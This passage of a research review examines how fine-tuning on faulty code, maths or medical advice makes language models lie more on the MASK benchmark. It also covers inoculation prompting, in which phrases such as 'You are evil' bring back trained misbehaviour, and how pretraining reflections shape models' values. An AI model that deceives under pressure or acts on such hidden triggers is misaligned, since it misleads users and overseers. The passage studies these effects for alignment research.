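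In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether emergent misalignment extends to lying. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B on faulty code, mathematics or medical advice, and other copies on correct examples from the same subjects. They then tested the models on parts of MASK, the test of lying under pressure. In the part that gives the model private facts, honesty was 57% after training on correct mathematics and 34% after faulty mathematics, compared with 55% and 38% for medical advice. In the disinformation part, honesty was 71% after secure code and 37% after insecure code, but it was higher after faulty mathematics than after correct mathematics.

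A second test measured how often a model's reasoning agreed with its belief but its final answer didn't. The rate of deception was 34% after training on seriously wrong medical advice and 22% after training on correct advice. The original model's rate was 27%, so part of the gap came from the correct examples making the model more honest.

Hu and colleagues also mixed bad medical advice into an ordinary set of instructions and answers. When the bad advice made up only 1% of the mixture, honesty on MASK fell by a quarter for one Qwen model and by 8% for Llama. The results for deception were more erratic. Llama was less deceptive with 5% bad advice than with none, and one category of the test seems to have had only about 16 cases. The precise threshold is therefore doubtful, but the main effect appeared again in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which followed the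 same method with four models and found that dishonesty and deception rose in all of them.

Inoculation prompting can prevent much of this damage by changing the training prompt. If the user explicitly asks for insecure code, an assistant that writes it is following instructions rather than betraying anyone. Marks and colleagues argue that the method works because the new prompt changes what each example implies about the Assistant's character.

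However, models can still learn the bad conduct and tie it to a context. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". With ordinary instructions, these models rarely misbehaved in other conversations. The misbehaviour returned when the researchers told them "You are evil", and even "You write insecure code" brought some of it back.

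Ordinary text may contain its own form of inoculation. When a novel introduces a character as a swindler, that description explains his lies, so a model can learn to predict them without treating them as normal. Nothing marks a bluff on a forum as dishonest unless somebody notices it and objects.

### False conclusions that didn't spread

The faulty examples in these experiments were both false and recognisably bad conduct. A 2026 experiment tried to isolate the effect of falsehood. The researchers gave Qwen 2.5 32B 400 blog posts and told it to argue for the most likely sex of each author and commit to an answer. The model was wrong 29% of the time. They fine-tuned one copy on the arguments with wrong answers and another on those with right answers. For a further comparison, they took arguments with right answers and reversed only the last line.

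They then tested the copies on other subjects, including 90 questions about topics censored in China. Training on true conclusions and training on false ones both reduced how often the model repeated the Chinese government's position by about 14 points, so the truth of the training answers can't have been the cause. The result was similar for Gemma 3 27B.

To find something closer to a lie, the researchers then selected 34 persuasive arguments for the wrong answer. A probe trained on the model's activations identified the author's true sex in 74% of these cases. Fine-tuning on these arguments made the model somewhat less honest about the censored topics, but didn't change its results on MASK. Adding a prompt that cast the model as a deceiver had no consistent effect.

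This null result is informative, but it covers a narrow kind of falsehood. Someone who wrongly guesses a stranger's gender has made a mistake, and nothing in most of these arguments suggests a wish to mislead. The probe was right 74% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, which is weak evidence that the model "knew" the answer. The 34 examples may also be too few to change much.

Scores on the censorship questions may reflect a model's political views as well as its honesty. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) fine-tuned Chinese models on several datasets meant to teach honesty and, for comparison, on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers. Training on Alpaca raised honesty scores too. But when DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, rewrote Alpaca's answers, the scores stayed close to where they had started. The original answers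 came from a Western model and may have taught the Chinese models different political views rather than a norm of honesty.

Good conduct can spread as well. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also became more willing to admit to hidden aims they had been given. An example of a speaker admitting and correcting her mistake shows a recognisable attitude to the truth, which an accurate guess about a blogger doesn't.

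### Why some lessons spread

The fine-tuning experiments differ in whether the examples come from one consistent character, whether they appear as the model's own replies, and whether any falsehoods look like wrongdoing.

| Examples | Consistent character | Model's own voice | Looks like wrongdoing | Effect on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions from one belief | Yes | Yes | No | Strong |
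| The same reactions on a worksheet | Yes | No | No | About half as strong |
| Faulty code, mathematics or medicine | Yes | Yes | Often | More lying in most tests |
| Faulty code with an inoculating prompt | Yes | Yes | The prompt accounts for it | Rare without a similar prompt |
| Wrong guesses about bloggers | Unclear | Yes | No | Little or none |

Training examples can change a model's behavior in other situations even when they don't look like wrongdoing, as the reactions to late buses show. But whether they look like wrongdoing seems to affect which behaviors change. Someone who gives dangerous medical advice is plausibly careless or malicious, and either sort of person might also lie. Anyone could misjudge a blogger's sex, so that mistake gives little reason to expect lying.

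Consistency also matters. The trained belief weakened when the researchers replaced some of the reactions with neutral ones, and it weakened further when the replacements came from a different belief. The effect of the model's own voice is harder to judge, because the phrase can mean text the model learns as its own replies or text it actually wrote. GPT-4o wrote the reactions, and the models learned them as their own replies. Qwen wrote the arguments about bloggers itself, so it already assigned high probability to most of their wording, and training on them had less to change. That could partly explain why the training had so little effect. Nobody has varied all three conditions in one experiment, so this comparison can only suggest what matters.

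### From fine-tuning to pretraining

A pretraining corpus is very unlike a few hundred examples from one character. Millions of people wrote it, some careful and some not, and almost none of it is in the model's own voice. If mixing just two beliefs weakens both, a base model is unlikely to take on any one writer's attitude to honesty as its default. But when the reactions weren't presented as Llama's own, they still had half to three-quarters of their effect on it, so a model can learn a good deal from other people's conduct. Unlike a base model, though, the models in that experiment had already been through post-training and had an assistant's voice to which they could attach what they learned.

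*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens (words and pieces of words), with short reflections inserted into about a tenth of the documents from the start of pretraining. The reflections made up only about 0.55% of the text. In each one, an assistant comments in the first person on what it has just read, often citing articles of a written constitution. The reflections therefore state a norm as well as apply it.

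After the same post-training, models trained on reflections throughout pretraining ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while models trained without reflections ranked learning and creativity highest. The rankings came from choices in two-option dilemmas, such as one where an AI finds that a trial of a life-saving drug used fabricated results and must either report this or keep the drug available to patients. Reflections in the third person did little to improve how well a smaller model followed the constitution, so writing them in the first person, as the model, seems to have mattered here too.

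Studies differ on whether the added text needs to appear early in training. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, reflections that appeared only near the end of pretraining left the model's ranking of values unchanged. Tice and colleagues got most of their benefit from documents added in the last 1% of training. After post-training, the model trained this way made misaligned choices 15% of the time, compared with 13% for a model trained on such documents throughout. Tice and colleagues' documents described situations much like those in the test, so the model may have needed less time to learn from them. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the benefit of starting early was also greater in the larger model, at 19 points on risky choices compared with about 4 in a small model.

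An early start led the model to make fewer risky choices only if the post-training examples were written in the same reflective voice, which connected the assistant to the character from pretraining. Both sets of pretraining experiments used choices between fixed options, and neither measured whether a model admits when it doesn't know an answer.

Researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then asked the model questions to which that article applied. The model pretrained on the reflections still cited the article 21% as often as it did after full post-training, while a model without reflections never cited it. This is the most direct sign that the assistant retained something from pretraining. Citing an article is only wording, but the model could have learned that wording, and when to use it, only from the pretraining text.
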